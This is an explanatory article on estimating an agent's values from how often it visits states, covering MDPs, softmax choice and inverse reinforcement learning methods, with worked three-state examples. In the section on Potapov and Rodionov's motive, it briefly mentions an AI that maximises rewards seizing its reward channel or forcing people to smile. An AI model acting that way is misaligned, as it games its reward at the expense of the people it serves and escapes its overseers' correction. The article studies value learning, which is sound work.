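# Estimating another agent's values from how often it visits states

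## The setting, the terms and a three-state example

Estimating an agent's values from its visits means working out what the agent wants from a record of where it goes. The observer is the person or machine that watches this agent, called the observed agent, and may later act on the result. To help the observed agent or respect its wishes, the observer must first learn what those wishes are, and it can rarely look them up. Steinhardt and Evans note in a post for the AI Alignment Forum that nobody observes human values directly, and that much of the record of human behaviour (videos, history books) does not separate what people did from the situation they were in. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention that the problem also arises in the study of animal behaviour and in engineering tasks whose objective is easier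 to demonstrate than to write down. Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, wanted an artificial agent to adopt the values of humans and other "mature" agents, and estimated those values from how often a state was visited.

### The Markov decision process

The standard model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. At each time step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), which depends only on s and a.

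That last condition is the Markov property. To satisfy it, the modeller has to include in each state everything that matters for what comes next. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of models of travellers' routes and daily schedules, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) point out that memory and habitual plans can violate the condition if the state leaves them out.

A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) that the agent takes action a in state s. The policy may be random, but these probabilities stay the same over time. The reward r(s,a) is what the agent gains immediately when it takes a in s. Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the next state as well. If the transition probabilities are fixed, this adds nothing, because averaging over the possible next states gives a reward that depends only on s and a and leaves the action values unchanged.

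The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it is delayed by one step and as about 0.35 if it is delayed by ten.

### Three meanings of "value"

In ordinary speech an agent's values are whatever it cares about. An MDP contains three quantities that fit this description. One is the reward itself. Another is the state value V(s), the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from state s onward:

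V(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s

The remaining one is the action value Q(s,a), the discounted sum that the agent can expect if it takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. The two sums depend on each other:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), summed over next states s′

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a), summed over actions a

These are a form of the Bellman equations, and for each policy exactly one pair of functions V and Q satisfies them. The optimal values are those of an agent that always takes the best action, and their equations have a maximum over actions in place of the average in the last line. The action gap of a state is the difference in value between its best and second-best actions.

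Reward can be low when action value is high, or the reverse. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. The reward on each of those days is low, but the action value of carrying on is high. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) gives an example of the reverse, in which a person would rather find a treasure than a carrot, but the treasure is so hard to reach that the person may still recommend a different path. The reward for the treasure is high, but the action value of setting out for it is low.

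It therefore matters which quantity an observer wants to estimate, because methods for working back from visits recover different ones. Counts of an agent's actions give evidence about its action values. Counts of states alone can yield state values, given further assumptions about how the agent moves. Inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer the agent's reward function from its behaviour. An observer can also estimate the policy itself, which is enough to predict what the agent will do next in familiar surroundings. Tran and colleagues warn that a model can match the observed paths without recovering the preferences behind them.

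### Visit frequency

The observer starts from the visit frequency, which is the share of time steps the agent spends in a state. Its two versions give slightly different numbers.

The simpler version is the long-run share. A reinforcement learning lecture from McGill University (2026) describes it as the fraction of time steps spent in s. As a formula, with T for the number of steps:

f(s) = limit, as T grows, of (1/T) Σ Pr(sₜ = s), summed over t = 0, …, T − 1

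The share of steps in which the agent is in s and takes action a is then f(s,a) = f(s) π(a|s). If the agent's policy can take it from every state to every other, f does not depend on where the agent started, and the share an observer counts in one record approaches f as the record grows.

The discounted version is the occupancy measure. It gives early visits more weight than late ones, at the same rate at which the agent discounts rewards:

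d(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Summing d(s,a) over actions gives d(s), the discounted frequency of the state. The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. Skalse and Abate count transitions (state, action, next state) and leave out this factor, so their measure adds up to 10 when γ = 0.9.

Unlike the long-run share, the occupancy measure depends on the starting state. Tran and colleagues interpret it as a flow, in which the mass in a state equals (1 − γ) times the mass that starts there plus γ times the mass that arrives from any state, including itself. As γ approaches 1, the starting state loses its influence, and d approaches f if the long-run share is the same from every starting state.

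The extra machinery has a purpose. An agent's expected discounted reward from the start is

Σ d(s,a) r(s,a) / (1 − γ), summed over all states and actions,

which splits the problem into a part that describes where the agent goes and a part that describes what it gains there. If an observer knew the rewards and the occupancies, simple multiplication would give the agent's total. Inferring the rewards from the occupancies is the harder direction.

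For problems with a fixed number of steps, Lindner and colleagues use a separate visitation probability for each step, which they compute from those at the previous step. In every version, visits are counted per step of the model, and a step need not last a fixed amount of time. Tran and colleagues note that when activities differ in length, visit counts measure time spent only after they are weighted by duration.

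### Softmax choice

To get from behaviour back to values, an observer needs an assumption about how the agent chooses. The simplest is that it always takes the best action, but people make mistakes and have limited information, so researchers often assume softmax choice instead. Under softmax choice the probability of an action grows exponentially with its action value:

π(a|s) = exp(β Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s,b)), summed over all actions b available in s

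The parameter beta (β) sets how strictly choices follow values. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. At any finite β, every action has a nonzero probability. Skalse and Abate call β a temperature parameter, while *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) uses "inverse temperature", which fits better because a higher β means less random choice.

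With only two actions, a and b, the formula reduces to

π(a|s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)]))

so that the probability depends only on β and on the difference between the two action values.

The formula doesn't specify which action values the agent uses, and models differ on this. Skalse and Abate's Boltzmann-rational agent applies softmax to the optimal action values, so it evaluates each action as if it would choose optimally from then on, although it will not. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* gives a more general definition, in which the values may come from any base policy. The Boltzmann-rational agent is the special case where the base policy is optimal.

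In a third model, maximum causal entropy, the agent maximises its discounted reward plus a bonus, weighted by α, for keeping its choices random. The result is again a softmax policy, with β = 1/α and "soft" action values that include future bonuses. Skalse and Abate defend it as a model of bounded rationality. For example, a traveller who knows that connections can go wrong may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several connections, even where a perfect planner would take the faster route.

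Tran and colleagues add that this kind of randomness can represent imprecise choice, variation in the agent's tastes that the observer cannot see, or a term the modeller added on purpose. These readings lead to different predictions about what the agent would do if circumstances changed.

### The example

A three-state MDP can show these quantities together. The agent starts at a hub, H, and can move left to L or right to R. From L or R, it can only return to H. Moves always succeed. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step in R and 0 for each step in H or L. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent chooses its move at H by softmax with β = 1.

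The action gap at H comes first, because the choice probabilities follow from it. A step in R pays 1 and leads back to H, while a step in L pays nothing and leads back to H:

V(R) = 1 + 0.9 V(H)

V(L) = 0 + 0.9 V(H)

The difference V(R) − V(L) is exactly 1. At H the agent is one step away from either side, so the difference counts at a discount:

Q(H,right) − Q(H,left) = 0.9 × [V(R) − V(L)] = 0.9

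The value of H has dropped out. The gap is therefore 0.9 whether the agent will later choose perfectly, by softmax or by tossing a coin, and the softmax models that differ elsewhere agree here. The maximum-entropy model with α = 1 gives the same gap for the same reason. The chance of going right is then

π(right|H) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.9)) = 0.711

and the chance of going left is 0.289. With other settings of β the same gap would produce quite different behaviour: a probability of going right of 0.500 at β = 0, 0.858 at β = 2 and 0.989 at β = 5.

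The visit frequencies need only one more observation. The agent is at H on every second step, so f(H) = 0.500, and R and L divide the other half in the proportions of the choice:

f(R) = 0.5 × 0.711 = 0.355

f(L) = 0.5 × 0.289 = 0.145

In a record of 1,000 steps, an observer should expect about 355 visits to R, with a standard deviation of about 10. The observer doesn't need to record actions separately in this example, because a visit to L or R shows which way the agent went. Visits would not always reveal the action in an environment where two actions can lead to the same state.

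For the state values, the agent at H expects either side one step later, with the probabilities just found. Substituting the expressions for V(R) and V(L) gives

V(H) = 0.9 × [0.711 V(R) + 0.289 V(L)] = 0.9 × [0.711 + 0.9 V(H)]

and solving for V(H) gives 0.640 / 0.19 = 3.37. It follows that V(R) = 4.03 and V(L) = 3.03. The two action values at H are 3.63 for right and 2.73 for left, which are 0.9 apart, as they should be. All of these are values under the agent's actual, imperfect policy. An agent that always went right would have state values of 5.26 at R, 4.74 at H and 4.26 at L.

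For an agent that starts at H, the occupancy measure gives discounted frequencies of 0.526 for H, 0.337 for R and 0.137 for L. H's frequency is slightly above its long-run share because the agent starts there and the first step has the most weight. Only R gives a reward, so the expected discounted reward from the start is 0.337 × 1 / 0.1 = 3.37, which confirms V(H).

| State | Reward | Visit frequency (long-run share) | Discounted occupancy, starting at H | State value |
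|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 3.37 |
| R | 1 | 0.355 | 0.337 | 4.03 |
| L | 0 | 0.145 | 0.137 | 3.03 |

In the table, the states rank H, R, L by visit frequency in both versions, but R, H, L by state value. R has the highest reward, and H and L tie at zero. The agent visits H more than three times as often as L, although both give zero reward and their state values differ by only 0.34.

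## Holding one's own action fixed and counting the other agent's visits

The agent in the three-state example visits the hub, H, often because it has to pass through it to get anywhere. Comparing visit counts across states therefore mixes what the agent wants with how the environment is laid out. Potapov and Rodionov's observer instead picks one state, tries its own actions there, and sees under which action that state occurs most often.

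### The motive

Potapov and Rodionov worry that an agent that maximises rewards might seize the channel that delivers them, or force people to smile instead of making them happy. They conclude that an agent should value states of the world, and that rewards should only start it learning those values. Humans could keep steering the agent's values, but Potapov and Rodionov expect permanent control to be difficult, so they want the agent to work out the values of mature agents by itself.

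The theoretical half of their paper extends AIXI, Hutter's idealised model of an agent that can learn any computable environment. The experiments use small Markov environments. The paper came out of a December 2012 conference in Oxford on the risks of general AI. Müller (2014) reports in the editorial to the resulting journal issue, *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, that the organisers accepted 11 of 39 submissions after double-blind review.

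In one of the two main experiments, a single agent received extra "social" rewards for a limited period, including a penalty of 100 for one dangerous action, and stored the action values it had learned by the end. Potapov and Rodionov then removed the social rewards and redrew the ordinary ones at random. An agent that added its stored values to the new rewards had 2.1 to 8.9% bad states, depending on the environment, compared with 30.2 to 78.4% for an agent that had only the new rewards.

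### What the observer sees

In the other experiment, an observer and an observed agent act at the same time in a shared environment. The next state depends on both actions, with probability P(s′|s,a₁,a₂), where a₁ is the observer's action and a₂ the observed agent's. The observer's reward is r₁ and the observed agent's is r₂. The observer should maximise r₁ + r₂, but it never receives r₂.

The observer records the states, its own rewards and its own actions. Its record doesn't contain a₂, r₂ or anything about how the observed agent chooses. After describing the experiment, Potapov and Rodionov remark that the method works even if the other agent's "actions and states are not observed", which is puzzling because the method counts visits to states. In that remark, "states" most likely means whatever the other agent perceives or stores internally. The observer can only count the states in its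 own record, which in this experiment are states of the shared environment.

Both agents therefore contribute to a visit to such a state. If the observer also likes the state and heads for it, the count goes up for a reason unrelated to the observed agent. To rule this out, the observer would have to keep its behaviour in all other states constant while it varies its action in one. Potapov and Rodionov do not describe what their observer does in the other states. With two or more observed agents, the counts would also reflect all their wishes together, and Potapov and Rodionov leave open how to combine the values of different agents.

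Both agents learn by SARSA, a standard reinforcement learning rule whose name lists the quantities it uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. After each step the agent adjusts its estimate for the action it has just taken:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The bracket contains the difference between the old estimate and a new one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next action. The learning rate α sets how much of this difference the agent adds to its old estimate. Both agents are ε-greedy, meaning they usually take the action with the highest estimate but pick at random with a small probability ε.

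An observer has to know that another agent exists before it can estimate that agent's values. Potapov and Rodionov treat this as a data compression problem. They compare the number of bits needed to describe the observer's record with and without a second agent in the model. The model without one is simpler, but it leaves out an action that affects the next state, so even a deterministic environment looks random, and each apparently random step takes extra bits to describe. The two-agent model needs more bits at the start, for the other agent's learning rule (a few tens of bytes), its rewards and a larger table of transitions. In their typical runs, the two-agent description was longer at first and shorter from some point on.

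This comparison can reveal that an agent is present, but it does not recover the agent's values. Potapov and Rodionov did not search for the best model or test how the description length changes when the observer guesses the other agent's action values wrongly. They also note that an agent whose strategy has settled becomes, in the limit, indistinguishable from part of the environment.

### The counting procedure

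To learn the values, the observer follows a special exploration policy:

1. It performs the same action a every time it is in state s, and keeps this up for some time.
2. It calculates how frequently state s occurs during that time.
3. It does the same for its other actions in s and compares the frequencies. The relative frequency for action a becomes the estimate Q′(s,a).

The procedure relies on the observed agent's reaction to what the observer does in s. The observed agent learns to steer towards s if the observer's action there benefits it, and to stay away if the action harms it.

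The action a in Q′(s,a) is the observer's own. Q′(s,a) estimates how good it is for the observed agent when the observer takes a in s, whereas an ordinary action value Q(s,a) measures how good an agent's action is for that same agent. An observer that wants to help needs Q′, since it can choose only its own actions.

The three-state example can illustrate the procedure if the observer gets a part in it. Suppose that in R, and only there, the observer can either leave the reward of 1 in place or block it. The movements stay as they were, and the observed agent still chooses at H by softmax with β = 1. If the observer always leaves the reward, R has its earlier visit frequency of 0.355. If it always blocks, the observed agent has no reason to prefer either side, and the frequency of R falls to 0.250. Potapov and Rodionov give no formula for the comparison. Dividing each frequency by the sum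 of the two gives

Q′(R,leave) = 0.355 / (0.355 + 0.250) = 0.587

Q′(R,block) = 0.250 / (0.355 + 0.250) = 0.413

The order is correct. The sizes are harder to judge, because it isn't obvious which true values they should match. The observed agent loses exactly 1 if it is blocked once. Blocking it permanently reduces the value of R from 4.03 to 0, because no reward is then left anywhere. The observed agent adapts to what the observer does permanently, so the frequencies reflect permanent policies, but the observer may want to decide about a single occasion.

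### The results

Potapov and Rodionov ran the two-agent experiment in deterministic and stochastic environments. They do not state how many states and actions these had, how long the observer held each action or which learning rates they used. They describe the single-agent environments, which have a starting state followed by ten levels of five states each, 51 states in all. The agent moves down one level per step and returns from the last level to the start. In the deterministic version, each state on the intermediate levels has four actions, each leading to one state on the next level. Two stochastic versions have two actions with two possible outcomes each.

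They compared three kinds of observer. The pattern was much the same in deterministic and stochastic environments:

| Observer | What it maximises | Average reward of the observed agent | Average reward of the observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | r₁ | Lowest of the three | Higher than for the other two |
| Given the observed agent's rewards | r₁ + r₂ | Higher | Lower than for the selfish observer |
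| Using reconstructed values | r₁ + Q′ | Almost equal to the row above | Lower than for the selfish observer |

The paper shows the averages as columns in a chart, without numerical values, and calls them typical results. It does not report how much they varied between runs. Potapov and Rodionov consider the observer's loss of its own reward acceptable because the observer's more important goal is to maximise r₂. They kept r₁ in the sum because an agent's own rewards can contain useful information about survival.

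They write that the observer cannot reconstruct the other agent's precise values and does not need to, as long as the estimates let it choose adequate actions. They report no comparison between Q′ and the true action values, and no threshold below which the estimates would have been too poor to use. Their only evidence that the estimates were adequate is the near-equal rewards in the last two rows, which suggest that the observer mostly made the right choices in these environments. It could have done so with estimates that were far off in size but in roughly the right order.

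The two-agent experiment appears to have no published replication. The original reports no figures, no run-to-run variation and few of its settings, so it is best treated as a demonstration that the method can work.

### Intervening and watching

A passive observer can only compare the visit frequencies that happen to occur. These differ between states for many reasons, often mainly the layout of the environment. Comparing how often the other agent visits the same state under two different actions by the observer removes much of the layout's effect, because the layout is the same both times apart from what the observer's action changes.

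Setting the action on purpose also helps show whether it caused a change in visits. Suppose a passive observer has a record of a helper who sometimes leaves the reward in R and sometimes blocks it, and the agent visits R more often when the helper leaves it. The helper may have caused the extra visits. It may also have left the reward because the agent was already coming often, or something missing from the record may have affected both. An observer that decides by itself when to leave or block the reward can exclude the last two explanations, provided that nothing else changes at the same time. Because the observed agent keeps learning, it would be safer to alternate between the actions several times than to test each once.

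Later work on inverse reinforcement learning supports the case for intervention. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) studies an observer that shares a reward function with its partner but does not know it. Whenever the observer commits to a policy, it in effect designs an environment for its partner. In one test, the observer unlocks doors in a 7-by-7 maze while the partner moves a cart towards rewards that only the partner knows.

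When the partner responded optimally and the observer saw the partner's full policy, an observer that changed its own policy between episodes had much lower regret after a few episodes than one that inferred the rewards from the partner's response to a single policy. The same was true in random MDPs with 200 states. In other runs, the partner chose actions by softmax with β = 10 and the observer saw only the partner's path. In those runs, more paths from the same environment improved the estimate, but paths from new environments improved it much more.

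*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of a shared reward, which brings its setting closer to that of Potapov and Rodionov. In a navigation task with a human, a robot that kept updating both its estimate and its own behaviour had a cumulative reward of −21.1, close to the −20.2 of a robot that knew all the rewards. A robot that learned only from the human's responses to its initial behaviour had −101.5.

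These later experiments fit a reward function to the observed behaviour using a model of how the other agent plans, so none of them tests visit counting. Kleine Büning and colleagues also assume that both agents know the transition probabilities. As in the 2013 procedure, the observer varies its own behaviour and learns from the other agent's response.

### When the counts give the wrong answer

A visit count can mislead even when the observer controls its own actions. One reason is that the observed agent cannot avoid some states, such as H in the three-state example. Whether the observer gives a reward of 10 at H or nothing, the visit frequency would be 0.500, so the procedure would rate the two actions as equally desirable. The agent also cannot avoid the starting state of the layered environments, since it returns there every 11 steps regardless of its choices.

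More seriously, the observer's action can change the number of visits directly. Suppose the observer can act in L instead of R, and one of its actions is to hold the door shut, so that the agent fails to leave L half of the time. This is bad for the agent, which earns nothing in L. If its choices follow the action values under its own policy, the value of L falls from 3.03 to 2.69, and the probability that the agent goes left falls from 0.289 to 0.242. But each time it goes left, it spends two steps in L on average, so the visit frequency of L rises from 0.145 to 0.216. The procedure therefore scores holding the door shut as something the agent likes.

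In this case the observer could avoid the mistake by counting arrivals in L instead of time steps spent there. This fix would not work in general, because an action can also send the agent away and bring it back by a short route. The observer needs to know how the visits would have changed if the agent had not cared, and the procedure does not check this.

### The missing scale

Potapov and Rodionov mention that Q′ should in general be normalised somehow, but that this was not necessary in their experiments. The three-state example shows how it can become necessary. Suppose that the observer gains 0.5 for itself each time it blocks the reward in R. On a single visit, leaving the reward gives the two agents a total of 1 and blocking it gives them 0.5, so an observer that maximises r₁ + r₂ should leave it. With the reconstructed values the sums are

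leave: 0 + 0.587 = 0.587

block: 0.5 + 0.413 = 0.913

and the observer blocks. If it had multiplied Q′ by 10 beforehand, it would have left the reward alone. The visits themselves do not determine which factor is right.

The relative frequency also depends on how strictly the observed agent follows its values. With the same reward, the estimate for leaving the reward would be 0.664 instead of 0.587 at β = 5, and 0.500 at β = 0. Under softmax choice, log ratios of counts would at least be proportional to differences in value.

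The agents in the experiment were ε-greedy, which makes the sizes even less informative. With ε = 0.1, an agent that has finished learning goes right 95% of the time, whether the reward in R is 0.1, 1 or 10. We can infer from its visits that it prefers R to L, but not how strongly.

In the single-agent experiment, Potapov and Rodionov did rescale the stored values before adding them to the rewards. They multiplied the values by 1 − γ, which converts a discounted sum into an amount per step, and by another factor that balances social against ordinary rewards. The observer in the two-agent experiment would need a similar rescaling, but would have to choose the balancing factor without having received r₂.

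Better inference does not entirely remove this difficulty. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the observer can create any transition probabilities, it has a policy to which the other agent's optimal response identifies the reward function up to a positive factor and an added constant. No experiment of this kind can identify the rewards more precisely, because an optimal agent behaves the same way if all its rewards double.

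Experiments can, however, determine how two of the agent's rewards compare. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an example in which the observer varies the distances to two rewarding states, x and y. The agent prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent still prefers x when x is 10 steps away and y is 4, the reward in y must be between 0.48 and 0.53 of the reward in x. Unlike relative visit frequencies, distance provides a common measure for the two rewards.

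### Waiting for the agent to adapt

The observed agent learns which action the observer is holding fixed only by visiting the state, and until then its visits reflect what the observer did before. With a learning rate of 0.1, each visit to R removes a tenth of the remaining difference between the agent's estimate for R and the new target. Removing 90% of the difference takes 22 visits, or 60 to 90 steps at the frequencies in the example. The estimates for the moves at H also have to adjust, and the target shifts as they do. An observer that starts counting immediately will therefore underestimate the effect of its action.

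An agent that learns to avoid a state also stops gathering information about it. Suppose the observer blocks the reward for a long time and then stops blocking it. A SARSA agent that now goes to R only when it explores at random will be slow to learn that the reward is back.

Kleine Büning and colleagues remove the delay by assuming that the observer commits to a policy at the start of each episode and that its partner sees this policy before responding. An alternative is to use the learning itself as evidence. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner (2020)*, the observer sees a sequence of policies from an agent that is still improving and looks for the reward function that explains each change in policy. This observer would not have to wait for the agent to settle, but it needs a model of how the agent learns.

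The counting also takes time. Once the observed agent has adapted, the difference of 0.105 between leaving and blocking would be only about two standard deviations after 100 steps under each action, and about seven after 1,000. In an environment with 51 states and four observer actions in each, the observer would have to count visits for 204 combinations of state and action, and wait for the observed agent to adapt each time. The observer could vary its actions in several states at once, but then a change in the visits to one state might be due to the observer's action in another.

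Learning this way also harms the agent whose values the observer wants to serve. To find out that blocking the reward is unwelcome, the observer has to block it for a while, and every 100 steps of blocking deprive the observed agent of about 36 units of reward.

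## Estimating action values from counts of choices

An observer that can see which action the agent takes in each state can learn the agent's preferences by counting the agent's choices, without blocking anything or otherwise changing the environment. The layout of the environment still affects how often the agent arrives in a state, but the observer only compares choices the agent makes after arriving there.

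Let n(s) be the number of recorded visits to state s, and n(s,a) the number of those visits in which the agent took action a. The estimated choice probability is

π̂(a|s) = n(s,a) / n(s)

If the agent chooses by softmax, the probabilities of two actions a and b in the same state have the same denominator, which cancels when we divide one by the other:

π(a|s) / π(b|s) = exp(β Q(s,a)) / exp(β Q(s,b)) = exp(β [Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)])

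Taking logarithms gives

log [π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = β [Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)]

With the estimated probabilities on the left, n(s) cancels too, so the estimate is simply the logarithm of n(s,a)/n(s,b).

### Differences and levels

The log ratio measures the difference between two action values in one state, not how high they are. At H the action values are 3.63 for right and 2.73 for left. If both were 100 higher, the agent would still go right 71% of the time. The counts therefore can't show whether the agent likes being at H, or how the value of a move at H compares with that of a move in another state.

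Raw frequencies distort even the differences between action values. Suppose a state has three actions worth 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1. The agent takes them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time, so equal differences in value become differences of 15 and 42 percentage points. Frequencies also depend on the number of alternatives. If H had a third exit, to a state as unrewarding as L, the share of right would fall from 0.711 to 0.552, but the difference in value between right and left and the log ratio of their frequencies would both stay at 0.9.

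This last property can mislead if the softmax model is wrong. If the third exit were a second door to L, a real agent might split its visits to L equally between the two doors and go right as often as before. The log ratio of right to either door would then be 1.6, even though no value had changed. Tran and colleagues discuss the same problem for routes that share roads.

The estimator also fails for ε-greedy agents, such as those in the 2013 experiment. With ε = 0.1, the log ratio is 2.94 whatever the size of the gap.

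### Sampling error

Suppose that in 100 visits to H the agent goes right 71 times and left 29 times. The log ratio is log(71/29) = 0.90. If the choices are independent and the policy stays the same, its standard error is approximately

√(1/n(s,a) + 1/n(s,b)) = √(1/71 + 1/29) = 0.22

and the 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 1.33. The true gap is 0.9. The observer can be confident that the agent prefers right, but the data are compatible with a gap half as large or almost one and a half times as large.

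The rarer action contributes most of the error, here 71% of the variance. Halving the standard error takes four times as many visits. The record of 1,000 steps from the first section contains about 500 visits to H and would give a standard error of 0.10. The number of visits needed to rank the actions correctly depends on both this error and the gap between the actions' values.

### Actions the agent never took

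An action with a count of zero has a log ratio of minus infinity. A consistent agent can easily produce a zero count. At β = 5, the agent goes left only 1.1% of the time, so it never goes left in a third of records with 100 visits to H.

A common remedy is to add a small number to every count. Adding 0.5 lowers the earlier estimate only from 0.90 to 0.89. With counts of 100 and 0, however, the result depends heavily on the correction. Adding 0.5 gives a log ratio of 5.3, adding 1 gives 4.6, and replacing the zero probability with one in a million gives 13.8. The true log ratio at β = 5 is 4.5.

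In Bayesian terms, the added numbers represent a prior belief about the choice probabilities (a Dirichlet prior). When a count is zero, this prior largely determines the estimate, so it may be more honest to report a bound. If the agent has not gone left in 100 visits, the probability of left is below about 3% with 95% confidence, so the log ratio is at least about 3.5.

The observer can also use counts from similar states. Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, suggest handling "empty or sparse cells" with a kernel estimator, which averages choices over neighbouring states and gives the nearest ones the most weight. The averaging biases the estimate if neighbouring states differ, and Hotz and Miller combine several estimates to remove the bias in large samples.

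None of these remedies helps if the agent could not have taken the action or did not know about it, because the observer would then wrongly infer that the agent assigns the action a low value.

### The unknown beta

The log ratio estimates β times the gap, so a log ratio of 0.90 implies a gap of 0.90 only if β = 1. The same counts imply a gap of 0.45 if β = 2 and 1.80 if β = 0.5. Many methods set β to 1, which measures the agent's values in units of the randomness in its choices.

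If β is the same in every state, the observer can still compare gaps across states. A log ratio of 1.8 in another state would mean a gap twice as large as at H. If the agent is more careful in some states than in others, this comparison fails too. Not knowing the scale matters most when the observer has to weigh the agent's values against its own.

### Hotz and Miller's inversion

The economists Hotz and Miller wanted to estimate the preferences behind choices with long-term consequences. Most earlier methods solved the agent's whole decision problem by working backwards from its last period, and repeated this for every candidate set of preferences. Hotz and Miller avoided this by using observed choice frequencies.

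In Hotz and Miller's model, the agent always takes the best action, but each action's payoff includes a random shock that only the agent knows, so the choices look random to the researcher. Hotz and Miller prove that the mapping from value differences to choice probabilities is invertible, so the probabilities determine the differences. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel (Type I extreme value) distribution, the choice probabilities are a softmax of the values, and the difference between two actions' values is the log of the ratio of their probabilities.

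The inverse depends on the distribution of the shocks. If the shocks were normal with the same spread, 71 choices out of 100 would imply a gap of 1.00 instead of 0.90. According to the survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), the inversion usually relies on shocks that add to the payoffs and have no upper or lower limit, although a weaker condition is enough. The range matters because an action worse by 5 and one worse by 50 would both have a frequency of zero if shocks could never exceed 1.

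One of Hotz and Miller's examples shows how the inversion saves work. In each period, a couple decides whether to be sterilised. Sterilisation is irreversible, so its value follows directly from the number of children the couple already has. The value of remaining fertile is harder to calculate because it includes all later decisions. But the log ratio of the two choice probabilities in the next period gives the difference in value between remaining fertile and sterilisation at that point, so the researcher doesn't need to look any further ahead. Hotz and Miller estimated a richer version, with temporary contraception as a third option, from a 1975 survey of married couples in the United States. *A Simulation Estimator for Dynamic Models of Discrete Choice* (Hotz, Miller and colleagues, 1994) combines the same inversion with simulation, which removes the need for an irreversible action.

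The method requires a record of every lasting influence on the choice. Hotz and Miller say it cannot handle, for example, workers' beliefs about how well a job suits them. They also pool data from many couples and assume that couples with the same recorded history have the same choice probabilities. An observer who follows one agent for a long time doesn't need to pool data but still needs to record the right state.

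*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the shock model and the maximum causal entropy model from the first section produce the same action values and the same distribution of paths when their scales match. We therefore cannot tell from a record of states and actions whether the agent responds to hidden shocks or randomises on purpose.

### From log ratios to rewards

An action can be attractive because it brings immediate reward or because it leads to good states. To separate the two, the observer has to subtract the value of those later states from the action value, which requires the absolute levels of the values as well as the differences between them.

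The usual solution in econometrics is to assume that one action in each state, the anchor, has a known reward, typically 0. In a well-known model of bus maintenance, for example, the anchor is replacing the engine. Kang shows that for β = 1 the state values then follow from

V(s) = γ E[V(s′) | s, anchor] − log π(anchor|s)

which contains no unknown rewards. The last term is large when the agent rarely takes the anchor, because the state must then offer something much better. These are the "soft" values of the maximum-entropy model, which include the bonus for randomness.

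In the three-state example, suppose the anchors are left at H and the only available action in each of L and R. The equation gives V(H) = 6.53 and V(L) = V(R) = 5.88. Subtracting the discounted future value from the action value of right leaves a reward of 0.90 for moving right. The true reward is 1, received one step later for being in R. Because the reward assumed for the anchor in R was wrong, the method assigned the discounted reward to the move into R. With the correct reward of 1 in R, it would have given the move a reward of 0.

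Kalweit, Werling and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, do without anchors. Their method, inverse action-value iteration, assumes that the agent applies softmax with β = 1 to the optimal action values, and that the observer knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor. It works backwards from the states in which an episode ends:

1. Estimate the choice probabilities in state s from the counts.
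2. For each action, subtract the discounted value of the best action in the next state from the log probability: η(s,a) = log π̂(a|s) − γ E[max Q(s′,a′)].
3. Find rewards such that r(s,a) − η(s,a) is the same for every action in s. This is a system of linear equations with one equation per action.
4. Calculate Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[max Q(s′,a′)] and continue with the states that lead to s.

Step 3 combines the log ratio with the Bellman equation, which shows that the difference between two rewards equals the log ratio minus the difference between the two discounted future values. If the environment has loops and no clear end, the method repeats the steps until the values stop changing.

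A variant called inverse Q-learning needs no transition probabilities. It counts how often each action is taken in each state and adjusts its estimates after every observed step. Kalweit and colleagues limit the log probabilities and skip actions whose estimated probability is close to zero to avoid infinite logarithms.

They write that the method can recover the agent's true reward function, but their proof supports a weaker claim. For a state with n actions, only n − 1 of the n equations are independent, so adding a constant to all rewards in the state gives another solution. In the example, L and R have only one action each, so the equations don't restrict their rewards. If we set these to 0, the equations at H require only that the reward for right exceed the reward for left by 0.90. A solver that picks the smallest solution would return 0.45 for right and −0.45 for left.

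| Reward function | Moving right at H | Moving left at H | Step in R | Step in L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| With anchors set to 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inverse action-value iteration | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0 | 0 |

All three make the agent go right 71% of the time.

### Experiments and later uses

Kalweit and colleagues tested the method in Objectworld, a 32-by-32 grid where coloured objects determine the rewards. The agent has five actions, and 30% of its moves go in a random direction. The observer received 1.7 million steps, about 1,660 per cell, with choice frequencies that matched the softmax model exactly. The loss in the table is the difference in value between the agent's policy and the one derived from the learned rewards, both measured under the true rewards.

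| Method | Loss | Time to converge |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse action-value iteration | 0.09 | 1.8 minutes |
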